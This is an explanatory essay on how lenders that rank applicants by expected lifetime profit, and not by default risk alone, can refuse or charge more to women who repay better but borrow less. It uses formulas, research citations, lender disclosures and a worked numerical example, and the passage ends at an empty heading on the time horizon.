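# Lifetime value in lending algorithms and unequal outcomes for women

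## What a credit score predicts and what a lender decides

A lender can refuse the safer of two loan applicants because it expects to earn less from her. This can happen wherever a lender ranks applicants by *lifetime value* as well as by their chance of repaying. Lifetime value is the income the lender expects from a customer over the whole relationship, minus losses and costs. If female applicants tend to borrow less or pay fewer fees, the lender can rank them lower without rating them as riskier.

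### What a credit score estimates

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. The best-known American version, Fair Isaac's FICO score, runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's credit card manual whose text dates from 2007, FICO scores rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent in the 24 months after scoring. Equifax, one of the three credit bureaus that supply records for the score, puts the threshold for serious delinquency at more than 90 days late. The score is based on a person's past payments, current debts, age of credit, recent applications and the types of credit available to her. It does not take into account the size or price of the loan she is applying for.

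Behind most scores stands a *default probability*, the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period. Thomas, in *Consumer Credit Modelling*, a survey from about 2003, gives the most common way of estimating it, logistic regression:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₀ + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₘXₘ

Here p is the default probability, the X's are facts about the applicant, and the w's are weights that the modeller fits to the records of past borrowers. The formula uses a logarithm because the right-hand side can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

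For a long time lenders hardly used the value of p itself. As Thomas points out, they only needed it to rank applicants correctly. They chose a cut-off based on how many people they wanted to accept and how many bad loans they could tolerate at the margin, and refused everyone on the wrong side of it.

A lender that uses p to set a price or a loan size needs p to be *calibrated* as well as to rank borrowers in the right order. The online textbook chapter *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation* explains that p is calibrated if borrowers with a predicted probability p go on to default at the rate p.

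A model can pass this test overall and fail it within a group. Suppose a model assigns a default probability of 10 per cent to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 120 of the men and 80 of the women default. The overall rate is 10 per cent, as predicted, but the model has overstated the women's risk and understated the men's. A lender that turns women away because of that 10 per cent estimate misjudges their default risk, and a better default model would correct the error. Lifetime value raises a separate problem, because a gap in value between men and women can remain even when the default predictions are right for both.

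### Expected loss and the missing term

Default probability is one of three parts of what a lender expects to lose. The formula below comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a guide to the international rules on bank capital:

Expected loss = default probability × exposure at default × loss given default

Exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe if she defaults. On a credit card it includes money she has not yet drawn but probably will. Loss given default is the share of that amount the lender never recovers. If the probability of default is 10 per cent, the exposure is $1,000 and the loss given default is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 0.10 × $1,000 × 0.60 = $60.

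Banks treat expected losses as an ordinary cost of business and cover them partly through the prices they charge. Whether a $60 loss is too much depends on what the loan earns, which the formula leaves out.

A simple case makes the dependence exact. Let a lender earn r on each dollar if the borrower repays and lose the unrecoverable share, LGD, if she defaults, and leave out all other costs. The expected profit per dollar is (1 − p) × r − p × LGD, which is positive only when

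p < r / (r + LGD).

If a lender loses 60 per cent of a loan when the borrower defaults (the loss given default, or LGD) and earns a return, r, of 12 per cent when the loan is repaid, it can accept default probabilities up to 16.7 per cent without expecting a loss. If r is 6 per cent, the ceiling drops to 9.1 per cent. As long as r and LGD are the same for everyone, ranking people by default probability also ranks them by expected profit, so the lender needs only a default score. If r varies from person to person, the two rankings can differ. At the same LGD, the lender loses an average of $6 per $1,000 lent to a borrower with a 10 per cent default probability and an r of 6 per cent, but earns $12 if the default probability is 15 per cent and r is 12 per cent. A lender that decides by expected profit therefore refuses the borrower who is less likely to default.

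The British payday loan market is a real example of a cut-off that moves with the lender's income. While preparing a price cap for these loans, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK consumer credit, collected records of 16 million loans made in 2012 and 2013 and modelled the profit on each customer. The FCA (2014) concluded that high prices had made lenders willing to take on borrowers with high default rates, and that a cap on interest would lead them to drop the riskier ones. The regulator assumed that firms refuse customers who lose them money, so its model is not independent proof that they do. But it had detailed data on 89 per cent of the market, and it judged profit per customer a good enough guide to reproduce the firms' lending decisions.

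### The decisions a lender automates

A lender decides whom to advertise to, whom to approve, how much to lend, at what price, and when to raise a limit. A model that predicts default can inform all of these decisions, but the lender can make very few of them from its predictions alone.

Lenders begin selecting customers before anyone applies. They spend money on marketing and onboarding, known as the *acquisition cost* of a customer, and try not to spend it on people who will ignore the offer. The FDIC describes response scores, which identify the people most likely to respond, and revenue scores, which rank prospects by the revenue expected in the first 12 months. Revenue scores are based on factors such as how much of her credit limit a person uses and how large a balance she carries from month to month. Banks screen prospects using these scores together with bureau scores. Someone with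 an excellent repayment record may therefore never receive an offer, and she will not be counted among the applicants a lender refused.

Default models are better suited to approval than to a lender's other decisions. If a loan has a fixed size and price and earns roughly the same from every borrower, the lender needs only a default probability and a cut-off to decide whom to approve. The lender still has to choose the cut-off, and the inequality above shows that this choice depends on how much the loan earns.

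Setting the loan amount is harder. A bigger loan raises both the exposure at default and the interest the lender can earn, and a default model covers only the exposure. The lender can use it to cap the loan at a safe amount, but not to determine whether lending an extra $500 would be profitable.

A default model gives a lender a rough minimum price, since interest has to cover the expected loss and the lender's other costs. How far above that minimum the lender can go depends on the borrower's *price sensitivity*, or how much her demand falls when the rate or fee rises. Thomas pointed out early on that choosing a price for a customer takes more elaborate modelling than deciding whether to accept her at a given price, because the lender also has to predict who will leave for a competitor.

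Decisions about raising a limit come later, when the lender has its own record of the customer. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners at the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, describes models for these decisions, which estimate how a customer's behaviour, or the profit on her account, would respond to different changes in the limit. Two people who start with the same card and limit can have different limits years later, though neither has applied for anything.

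Revenue forecasts sometimes benefit safe customers. The FDIC describes banks using revenue scores on existing accounts to cut rates or waive fees for low-risk, loyal card holders, and to charge more to those who are riskier or less loyal. But the opposite seems more common on American cards. The OCC warns that revenue and response scores generally rise with risk, because riskier borrowers bring in more through pricing and fees and answer offers more readily. A bank that filters prospects by risk and then by revenue therefore partly undoes the first filter. The OCC does not give separate figures for women and men in this warning.

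It is hard to tell how far lenders have moved from predicting default to predicting profit. When Thomas wrote, there was "a limited movement" from scoring the risk on one product towards scoring a customer's total profitability, mostly in pilot schemes. *Credit scoring for profitability objectives*, a Lancaster University working paper, argues that sorting people into good and bad payers misstates what commercial lenders want, which is better described by revenue, bad debt and profit. Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues proposed judging credit-scoring models by the profit they would produce as well as by classification accuracy. The OCC now lists models that project a customer's revenue and losses over the life of a loan among those banks may use to acquire customers, underwrite loans and manage accounts. This shows that supervisors are familiar with the practice, but not how many approvals depend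 on it.

### Credit risk, affordability and value

People often use "creditworthy" for three different things: whether a borrower will repay (credit risk), whether she can repay without hardship (affordability), and whether she will be profitable (called value here).

British rules treat the risk that a customer will miss payments separately from the risk to the customer. Under the FCA's *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment* (2018), a lender must consider both. The customer must be able to repay on time without borrowing more, missing other payments she is bound to make, or significantly harming her finances. She can use her own income or savings, or someone else's income if the lender can reasonably expect it to be available to her. A woman with no earnings of her own can therefore pass the affordability test on a partner's wages.

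A borrower can easily do well on one of credit risk, affordability and profitability but badly on another. Someone who pays every instalment by letting her rent fall behind is a good credit risk and may be profitable, but she can't afford the loan. A cardholder who can easily afford her bill and clears it every month is also a good credit risk, but she may earn the bank very little.

Lenders have their own reasons to assess risk and value, but may have less reason to assess affordability. When it issued the rules, the FCA said in *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2018) that most firms have a strong commercial incentive to assess credit risk, but may have less incentive to consider harm to a customer's wider finances if she will still be profitable. It added that affordability has no established measure comparable to the probability of default, which makes it harder to build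 into an automated system.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) also requires creditors to assess creditworthiness "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. The directive set 20 November 2026 as its date of application. Such a duty protects people from loans they cannot afford, but it does much less for someone who could comfortably afford a loan and does not get one because she would earn the lender too little.

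### Gender-blind models

Many lenders respond to questions about discrimination by pointing out that their model is *gender-blind*, meaning it does not take gender as an input. In some countries, including the United States, the law bars lenders from using sex in a credit decision, and some lending apps do not collect it.

Other inputs, called proxies, may still carry information about gender. Obvious proxies include job type, the steadiness of a person's cash flow and, where women earn less than men, income. In *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith (2025) interviewed people who build and run phone-based lending apps, and several accepted that their models could pick up gender without being given it. "It definitely gets learned," one executive told her. The interviews did not test how accurately anyone could infer gender from phone data.

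A single proxy may be a weak indicator of an applicant's sex. Smith cites figures showing that up to 92 per cent of working women in low-income countries are in informal jobs, compared with 87 per cent of men. Knowing that an applicant works informally therefore reveals very little about the applicant's sex. But a machine-learning model can combine many such inputs, which together may separate women from men far better than any one of them does.

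Some inputs also measure women less accurately. Smith observes that if a husband handles the household's money, the transactions on his wife's phone give an incomplete picture of what the family can afford. A model that estimates cash flow from her phone would then underestimate her ability to repay. Checking calibration separately for women and men can reveal this kind of error in predicting default.

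A model that doesn't use gender can make the same error even when its inputs are accurate. If the women among the 2,000 borrowers in the earlier example repay better than men with identical incomes, jobs and phone records, the model still has to give both the same 10 per cent. Proxies for gender could help the women here, because an input more common among women would reflect some of their better repayment.

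The effect of a gender proxy on women's scores therefore depends on what the model is trained to predict. If it predicts default, an input common among women can raise their scores when women repay well. If it predicts profit, the same input will lower their scores if the lender has earned less from women than from men, no matter how reliably the women repaid.

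## How a lender estimates lifetime value

To train a model on profit, a lender first needs a profit figure for each customer. Most of that profit lies in the future, so the lender must forecast it. For each period, it estimates how much the customer will bring in and cost, then reduces the result to account for the chance that she will have left by then. It then adds up the results for all periods.

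### The formula

Lifetime value, V, is

V = Σ S(t) × [income(t) − expected loss(t) − funding and servicing cost(t)] / (1 + d)^t − A

The sum runs over periods t = 1, 2, 3, ..., up to a horizon the lender chooses. S(t) is the chance that the customer is still active when period t begins, having neither left nor defaulted. The bracketed terms are forecasts for a customer who is still active. Income consists of interest, fees and, on a card, interchange, the small share of each purchase that goes to the card's issuer. The lender uses the Basel formula to calculate expected loss for each period. Funding cost is what the lender pays for the money it lends, and servicing cost covers work such as processing payments and answering customers. The discount rate d makes a dollar received later count for less than a dollar today. A is the acquisition cost, which the lender pays once, at the start.

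Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 122 million customers, defines lifetime value in its *Glossary* as the present value of the contribution margin (roughly, revenue minus the costs that each extra customer adds) over the whole relationship. The bank discounts at 12 per cent a year, which makes a dollar expected in the tenth year worth 32 cents now, and stops counting after ten years. It forecasts growth and customer departures using the history of earlier groups of customers and estimated inflation. It counts printing and shipping the card, buying credit data, and paid marketing as acquisition costs.

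Firms differ in which costs they subtract from revenue when they estimate lifetime value, and some subtract none. Smith describes lifetime value in lending as expected revenue from interest, fees and long-term engagement, minus acquisition and servicing costs, but does not list default losses or funding costs. Where women repay better than men, a measure that leaves out default losses ignores that advantage. A finding that women have a higher or lower lifetime value, such as the one in the International Finance Corporation survey that Smith cites, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which costs the lenders subtracted.

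### Estimating each term

To estimate S(t), lenders can use a survival model, a type of model that statisticians first developed to study how long patients live. The model estimates, for each period k, the chance h(k) that a customer who is still active will leave or default during that period. The chance of still being active at the start of period t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)).

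The method can use the records of customers who have not left yet, which matters to a young lender because most of its customers are still with it. It uses account ages, dates of last use, closures and defaults.

It is often hard for a lender to tell when a customer has left. A card holder may keep an unused account open for years, and a borrower on a loan app usually just stops coming back. Marketing researchers have dealt with the same problem in shops and online stores, where customers don't cancel anything. *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (Meierer, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents software for latent attrition models, which use the timing of past purchases to infer whether someone is probably still a customer. A lender can apply these models to the timing of repeat loans.

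Lenders can also use survival models to estimate the default term in the formula. A standard default model gives the chance of default within one set window, but the formula depends on when the borrower defaults, since one who defaults in her third year has already paid two years of interest. Nubank models time to default when it decides on higher card limits. Its data scientists first build a model that ranks customers by risk, then fit survival curves to the rankings. They can recalibrate the curves often, as the economy or the customers change, without changing the ranking model.

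Income needs a forecast of behaviour: how much the customer will borrow or spend, how fast she will repay, and which fees she will incur. The data are past balances, purchases, payments and late charges. For a transactor, the card holder who pays in full each month, the calculation is short. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015) gives the issuer's profit in one statement period, on a card with no annual fee or reward scheme, as

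profit = γB − νℓ

where B is the balance billed, γ is the issuer's income per dollar of purchases, ℓ is the credit limit and ν is the cost of funding each dollar of the limit. The funding cost here falls on the whole limit, used or not. A higher limit that produces no extra spending therefore makes the customer less valuable, even if she is certain to pay.

Revolvers, who carry a balance, take more modelling because the interest they owe depends on how much of the debt they leave unpaid. *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* (2026) models one year's profit on simulated card accounts. Each account starts with a balance, adds purchases and then repays a share of the total. If the account stays in good standing, the issuer counts the remaining debt at full value. If the issuer has to write the debt off, it recovers a fifth of the remaining principal and 40 per cent of the interest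 it would normally have collected. Interchange on the purchases adds to profit, while servicing and the cost of raising the limit reduce it. The percentages are assumptions, but the example shows that estimating a single year's profit on one card takes several separate forecasts.

The terms also affect one another. A larger loan changes both interest and exposure, and may make default more likely. *Multi-Treatment-DML* (2025) estimates the effect on default using a personal-loan dataset. Risk rose roughly linearly with the size of the limit increase, and much more steeply for customers with medium credit standing than for those with high standing. A lender that holds default probability fixed when estimating the value of larger loans will overstate it, especially for weaker borrowers.

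### From an estimate to a decision

Under the simplest rule, a value cutoff, the lender accepts an applicant if V is above zero or some higher figure it has set. Since every forecast in V can be wrong, a lender may add a margin for error. An interviewee in *Nubank culture and NPV discipline*, from the investor-research service In Practise, describes decisions that must have a positive net present value (the discounted sum in the formula) even if risk turns out worse than forecast, with a cushion of perhaps 10, 30 or 50 per cent. This is one person's account and does not prove how Nubank treats each applicant, but such a cushion would favour safe borrowers. If the lender raises every expected loss by 30 per cent, a customer with an expected loss of $60 must bring in another $18 to pass, while one with an expected loss of $20 must bring in only another $6.

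A payback window sets a stricter time limit, the period or number of loans within which a customer must earn back her acquisition cost. This matters to lenders because they normally lose money on a new customer at first. Kanaparti (2026), a director of data analytics at American Express, points out that marketing, sign-on bonuses and underwriting put a new card account at an immediate loss. One of Smith's interviewees, at a lending app company with global operations, listed the payback window among the questions her firm asks after predicting lifetime value, and added, "That's how we make decisions on approval."

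A value cutoff and a payback window can lead to different decisions about the same person. Suppose a customer costs $120 to acquire and earns the lender $50 in each year that she stays, after losses and running costs. Each year 20 per cent of such customers leave, and the lender discounts at 12 per cent. Over ten years she is worth $151 before acquisition cost and $31 after it, so she passes a value cutoff of zero. But she brings in $99, discounted, in the first three years and doesn't earn back the $120 until the fifth, so a lender with a three-year payback window refuses her even though it expects to make money on her.

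Payback windows favour people who borrow a lot early over those who borrow small amounts steadily over a long time. If women start with smaller loans than men, a short window can exclude them even when their ten-year value is the same as men's.

Lenders also divide value by acquisition cost. For the customer above, the ratio is 151 / 120, or about 1.26. A ratio above 1 means the same as a positive V, provided that the lender has not already subtracted acquisition cost from the numerator. Nubank describes its ratio as a measure of the return on marketing and other onboarding spending. The ratio suits that purpose because the lender is deciding how much to spend on advertising. It is less suited to approvals, because by the time someone applies, the lender has already paid for the advertisement that reached her and cannot get the money back by refusing her. Only the costs still to come, such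 as a bonus or printing a card, should count against her. A lender that counts the full acquisition cost against each applicant will turn away some who would have added to its profit.

Besides deciding whether to approve a customer, a lender can calculate V for each limit or price it might offer and choose the one with the highest V. The simulation in *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* does this with three options for a card limit: no change, a 10 per cent increase or a 25 per cent increase. If two options have equal value, the limit stays the same. With this method, a low estimate of value may lead to a smaller limit rather than a refusal, and the customer has no means of comparing that limit with anyone else's.

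### From default scores to profit models

The idea of setting credit by expected profit dates back to at least 1970, when Bierman and Hausman published a model in which the lender chose both whether to grant credit and how much. According to *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers*, they tied the amount offered to the probability of non-payment and assumed that a customer who missed a payment would bring in nothing afterwards. Dirickx and Wakeman dropped that assumption in 1976, so their model could account for customers who paid late but were still profitable.

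Profit scoring is the general name for models that predict a financial result, whereas a credit score predicts default. Thomas saw lenders beginning to try this approach. *Credit scoring for profitability objectives* used data to compare models that predict amounts of money with models that classify customers as defaulters or non-defaulters.

In peer-to-peer lending, where private individuals lend to each other over the internet, researchers can compare whether each loan was repaid with the return it earned. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) found that returns varied much more among defaulted loans than among repaid ones, and that some defaulted loans earned more than repaid ones. This can happen because a borrower who stops paying near the end of a high-interest loan may already have paid the lender a good return. The paper concludes that scores for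 default risk and return cannot replace each other, and recommends combining them.

Profit scoring in this form predicts one number for one loan. A card issuer makes a series of decisions about the same customer, and each affects what she does next. The usual tool for such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. The lender sorts accounts into states, for instance by recent payments and balance. For each state and each action it could take, such as a new limit or a new rate, it estimates the immediate profit and the chance of moving to every other state. The value W of an account in state s is then

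W(s) = max over actions a of { profit(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × W(s′) / (1 + d) }

where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the account moves from s to s′ after action a. Closed and defaulted accounts are states too, with no further income, so the equation needs no separate S(t). It differs from the formula for V in one respect: it assumes that the lender will go on making the most profitable choice in every later period.

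Bank One, then a large American card issuer, built such a system for real accounts. Trench, Pederson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards* that low interest rates can cut into profit, while raising limits indiscriminately exposes the bank to more losses. The system, called PORTICO, used each account's history of purchases, payments, profitability and delinquency risk to choose a rate and a limit for each card holder that would maximise the net present value of the whole portfolio. In benchmark tests lasting more than a year, it did better than the bank's existing method. Trench and colleagues estimated that choosing rates and limits this way could gain the bank over $75 million a year. The annual figure is a projection, but the tests make this stronger evidence than a simulation.

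Thomas and So (2011) later built a decision process for setting card limits in which the states come from the behavioural score, a credit score based on how the customer has handled the account so far. They tested whether the next state depends only on the present state or on the last two. The difference matters to a borrower with a middling score, because the right limit depends on whether the score is rising or falling.

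Other researchers kept the default model and changed the way of judging it. The expected maximum profit measure, which Verbraken and colleagues adapted to consumer credit, asks how much a lender would gain by using a given model to refuse people. In outline, the gain per dollar of loans applied for, at cut-off c, is

gain(c) = λ × D(c) − R × G(c)

D(c) is the share of all applicants who would have defaulted and are rejected at cut-off c. G(c) is the share of all applicants who would have repaid but are also rejected. λ is the fraction of a loan that the lender loses in a default, and R is the return on a loan that the borrower repays. λ varies from loan to loan, so the method finds the best cut-off for each possible λ and averages the resulting gains. *Profit maximizing logistic regression modeling for credit scoring* also builds the measure into training, using a search procedure that adjusts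 the model's weights to raise profit.

In this basic form, R is a single number for the whole portfolio. A lender can use it to choose a default model and a cut-off, but it does not rank customers by how much they will borrow. A lender can therefore be "profit-driven" in its choice of model without ranking applicants by lifetime value.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions work best from the results of earlier ones, combines these ideas. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) treats approval as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the lender decides on one applicant after another and sees results only for those it accepts. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) treats loan pricing as a Markov decision process. Its program learns a pricing policy offline, meaning from past records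 rather than by trying out prices on live customers, which would be costly.

More recent work on limits focuses on cause and effect. *Multi-Treatment-DML* estimates what a larger limit does to risk, and *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* uses an estimated profit function in choosing the limit. Some banks are only now moving away from manual decisions. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a project for Venezolano de Crédito, a Venezuelan bank where committees had traditionally set limits. The project trained neural networks and decision-tree models on the bank's data and assigned different costs to different kinds of wrong decision, which is a cruder treatment of profit than Bank One's two decades earlier.

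### What lenders disclose

In its *2004 annual report*, Capital One, one of the largest American card issuers, lists profitability among the factors it considers in credit decisions, along with the credit outlook, competition, the economy and regulation. The report also describes a strategy of testing many versions of the company's products on customers and using the results in its solicitations, credit lines, prices and efforts to keep customers.

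Capital One's undated job advertisement *Principal Associate, Data Scientist* describes a role building machine-learning models of customer lifetime value. The role is on a team that informs "the underwriting and marketing decisions" on charge cards for small businesses. This is direct evidence of lifetime value in underwriting, but for business customers.

The evidence for limit increases is similar but less explicit. Capital One's *Senior Manager, Data Scientist* (2026) describes a "valuations" team whose models power a programme that extends more than $12 billion of credit a year. According to the posting, the new hire's work will affect the programme's profit and loss. Capital One's *Senior Associate, Data Scientist* (2026) advertises a similar post focused on "high-value customers", to whom the bank wants to give "an optimal credit line". Neither posting uses the term lifetime value,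 but they make it likely that the bank weighs future profit when it raises limits. They do not show how much weight it gives to profit and how much to risk.

Nubank's documents suggest a greater focus on risk. The bank defines lifetime value precisely, but as a marketing measure. When its data scientists explain limit increases, they talk mainly about the probability and timing of default, and about balancing the customer's experience against a healthy operation. The company says it has gone through 17 generations of limit-increase models. Bloomberg Government's *Nubank Says AI Helped the Firm Boost Clients’ Credit-Card Limits* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the chief financial officer credited AI with better underwriting, and that the bank said AI features had helped it raise limits for some clients and had increased revenue and profit. A more accurate default model can thus raise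 both profit and limits without ranking customers by their expected income.

Two large lending app companies told Smith in interviews that lifetime value was a key component of their credit assessment. These are the clearest statements that lenders use it in consumer approvals. Together with Capital One's postings, they show that some lenders use lifetime value to decide who gets credit. They don't show how much it affects decisions at any of these lenders, because none has published its weights.

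### Where the estimates break down

Customer histories are usually too short for the forecasts that lenders build on them. Meierer and colleagues note that lifetime value models in general work from sparse purchase records and often predict a longer period than their data covers. A five-year-old lender that forecasts ten years of profit from each customer has no data on the last five years, so it has to assume that customers will behave then much as they did slightly earlier in the relationship.

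Short histories may be a bigger problem for women. If fewer women than men have used an app, the model's data includes fewer long customer histories from women, and its forecasts for women depend more on men's past behavior. Smith suggests that unequal access to smartphones may leave lenders with more data on men.

A lender learns whether someone repays, and what she is worth to it, only by lending to her. If its past cutoff excluded a certain kind of applicant, it has few records that could show the cutoff was wrong. Several of the firms Smith studied got around this by making small loans largely at random and watching who repaid. The bandit approach is similar but more systematic. It accepts some applicants the lender is unsure about in order to learn from their loans.

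Small loans made at random help a lender estimate default risk better than lifetime value. If a loan is due in a few weeks, the lender soon learns whether the borrower repays. It takes years to learn whether she comes back and borrows more, and a small loan does not show what she would have done with a large one.

A customer's recorded value depends partly on how the lender has treated her, which is the hardest problem in estimating it. Suppose two card holders each carry a balance equal to half their limit and pay 24 per cent interest. The one with a $1,000 limit pays $120 a year in interest, and the one with a $3,000 limit pays $360. A model trained on these records will predict three times as much interest from people who resemble the second card holder, though the lender's choice of limit may account for the whole difference. If the lender then raises limits for customers the model rates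 highly, later data will seem to confirm the ratings. Where a lender has given women lower limits in the past, for whatever reason, this loop can keep their estimated value low after the original reason has gone.

To break the loop, the lender has to know what each customer would have done with a different limit. It cannot observe this, because each customer has only one limit at a time. Nubank's *Beyond prediction machines* illustrates the problem with discount coupons. The company sees whether a person bought something with the coupon she received, but not how she would have responded to a larger or smaller one. Her sensitivity to the coupon is therefore missing from the data, so an ordinary predictive model cannot learn it.

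The cleanest remedy is an experiment in which the lender assigns credit limits at random among similar customers. Any difference in later profit then comes from the limits or from chance. *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* simulates this by giving each borrower one of the three limits with equal probability. Random limits on real cards cost the lender money because some will be too high.

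Statistical corrections are cheaper but less certain. Double machine learning, the method behind *Multi-Treatment-DML*, predicts both a customer's credit limit and her outcome from her characteristics, then checks whether the unexplained parts of the two are correlated. This isolates the effect of the limit only if the data include everything important that influenced both. If loan officers once kept women's limits low for unrecorded reasons that also affect later profit, the correction will not account for those reasons.

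Even with unbiased data, small changes in the assumptions can change V a lot. The customer who cost $120 to acquire is worth $31 over ten years if 80 per cent of such customers stay each year, $82 if 90 per cent stay, and minus $2 if 70 per cent stay. At the original 80 per cent, she is worth minus $21 over three years. A lender that is slightly wrong about how long women stay can therefore rank them well above or well below men, even if it predicts every default correctly.

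## How a safer borrower can be worth less to the lender

A lender can value a safer borrower below a riskier one even when all its predictions are correct. The following example uses invented figures, and other figures would give other results. The lender in it makes small, short-term loans and charges a flat fee on each.

### A worked example

The lender's expected profit on one loan is

(1 − p)fL + qkL − pL − cL − s

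L is the amount lent and p is the default probability. The lender collects its fee, a share f of the loan, only if the borrower repays. It also collects a late fee, a share k of the loan, on the proportion q of loans that borrowers pay late. If a borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole amount. Funding costs c for each dollar lent, and servicing costs a fixed sum s for each loan. Lifetime value is then

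V = n × (profit per loan) − A

where n is the number of loans and A is the acquisition cost. This version leaves out discounting, and it lets a borrower take all n loans even if she defaults on one of them.

Every borrower pays a 15 per cent fee and an 8 per cent late fee. Funding costs 1 per cent of the loan, servicing costs 1 dollar, and each customer takes eight loans and costs 25 dollars to acquire. The typical man and woman differ only in how much they borrow and how they repay.

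| Amounts in dollars | Typical man | Typical woman |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size | 100 | 60 |
| Default probability | 8% | 5% |
| Chance of paying late | 20% | 8% |
| Fee income per loan | 13.80 | 8.55 |
| Late-fee income per loan | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| Default loss per loan | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| Funding and servicing per loan | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Profit per loan | 5.40 | 4.33 |
| Return per unit lent | 5.4% | 7.2% |
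| Lifetime value | 18.2 | 9.7 |

The woman is less likely to default, less likely to pay late, and more profitable per dollar lent. Yet the lender expects to make almost twice as much from the man. If it approves only customers worth at least 15, it accepts him and refuses her. The same happens if it requires customers to cover their acquisition cost within five loans. By the fifth loan he has brought in 27.0, more than the 25 it cost to acquire him, while she has brought in 21.7 and doesn't cover her cost until the sixth.

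Refusing her may not be in the lender's interest, because her value is positive. If the lender has already spent the 25 by the time she applies, it gives up 34.7 by turning her away. A cutoff of 15 makes more sense for a lender that is short of funds or wants a margin for forecasting errors.

The lender could also approve her at a higher price. If she still borrowed and repaid as before, a fee of about 16.2 per cent would bring her value up to the cutoff, and a fee of about 16.9 per cent would make her worth as much to the lender as the man. The same calculation can therefore lead the lender to refuse the borrower who is less likely to default, or to charge her more.

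Each percentage-point drop in the woman's default probability adds 5.5 to her lifetime value, and at 3.4 per cent she would be worth slightly more to the lender than the man. Better repayment raises lifetime value, but in this example not by enough to make up for her smaller loans and lower late fees.

The example assumes that the lending relationship continues after a default, but this matters less. If a default ended the relationship, the man would take 6.1 loans on average and the woman 6.7. Their values to the lender would fall to 7.9 and 4.2, so he would still rank first, though neither would reach 15.

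Changing one input at a time shows where the gap comes from. Fixed costs take up a larger share of the income from small loans, fee income raises the value of borrowers who pay late, and the length of the time horizon determines how much loyalty adds to a borrower's value.

### Fixed costs and small loans

If the woman borrowed 100 each time, like the man, her lifetime value would be 38.1, more than twice his. If she borrowed 72 each time, their lifetime values would be equal.

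Part of this comes from loan size, since a percentage fee on a smaller loan brings in less money. The rest comes from fixed costs. The lender spends 8 on servicing and 25 on acquisition over eight loans, however much the customer borrows. That is 4.1 per cent of the 800 it lends to the man and 6.9 per cent of the 480 it lends to the woman. It earns more per dollar lent to her than to him before these costs (8.9 cents against 6.4), but less after them (2.0 cents against 2.3).

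Real lenders have large fixed costs too. Chen and Elliehausen (2020), in *The Cost Structure of Consumer Finance Companies*, used a Federal Reserve survey of American firms that mainly make personal cash loans. They estimated that in 2015 a loan cost about $340 to make and service, whatever its size. Losses, funding, taxes and the owners' return added 14.22 per cent of the average balance. The average balance on an instalment loan is about half the amount borrowed, so a $594 loan has to bring in about $383 to break even, and a loan twice that size only about $425.

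A lender can cover the fixed cost of a small loan by charging a higher rate, but the rate needed can be very high. Chen and Elliehausen put the break-even annual rate at 103.54 per cent on the $594 loan and 17.48 per cent on a loan of $13,057. Under a 36 per cent ceiling, which is often proposed, a loan has to be at least $2,530 to break even. A lender that cannot raise its rate, because of the law or because it charges everyone the same, has a reason to refuse people who want small loans.

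The estimate assumes that the $340 is the same for every loan, but other evidence also suggests that small loans cost more per dollar lent. Operating costs per dollar lent were much higher at firms with small average accounts than at firms with larger ones, a pattern that held up to an average account of about $3,000. In an earlier FDIC pilot, banks reported that larger loans brought in more revenue at no greater operating cost, and several asked the agency to raise the pilot's $1,000 limit. A phone app with few staff presumably spends far less than $340 on each loan, but its loans are also much smaller, so the fixed cost can still be a large share of the income.

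*Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009) covers 346 microlenders, which make very small loans to people on low incomes. At the median non-profit organisation, 85 per cent of borrowers were women, compared with 52 per cent at the median bank. The non-profits spent about half as much on each borrower as the banks, but their loans were so much smaller that their operating costs came to 26 per cent of the value of their loans, against 12 per cent at the banks. The share of lending that was overdue was similar in the two groups.

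These figures show that customers who repay well can be expensive to serve if they borrow little. They compare kinds of lender, so they do not show that women cost more than men at any one lender. To cover the cost of small loans, the non-profits charged more, about 25 per cent a year after inflation against 13 per cent at the banks. In *What Win-Win Lost*, Morduch and Ogden (2024) conclude that this was often not enough. Many microlenders never became fully profitable, because small loans cost too much to make and the high charges turned many customers away.

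### Late fees

Without late fees, the man in the example would be worth 5.4 to the lender and the woman 6.6, so their order would reverse. Over eight loans, late fees bring in 12.8 from him and 3.1 from her. This difference of 9.7 is larger than the gap of 8.5 between their lifetime values. The two are worth the same when the late fee is only about 1 per cent of the loan, and a higher fee makes him worth more.

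A lender that ranks customers this way does not reward them for paying on time. If the woman never paid late, her value to the lender would fall from 9.7 to 6.6, further below the cutoff, even though she would be no more likely to default.

Late payments also cost the lender money. Chen and Elliehausen describe staff repeatedly contacting overdue borrowers, and say that even accounts that are eventually paid in full can be quite costly to process. The example leaves this out because it sets the same servicing cost for everyone. Each late payment would have to cost the lender about 8.9, more than the man's late fee of 8, to close the gap between the man and the woman. A lender that only sends automatic reminders would spend far less than that, but one whose staff phone each late payer several times might not.

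In Smith's interviews, lenders associated male borrowers with larger loans and more late payments, differences in the same direction as those in the example. She suggests that late fees may raise men's lifetime value, but she had no account records to measure this.

### The horizon

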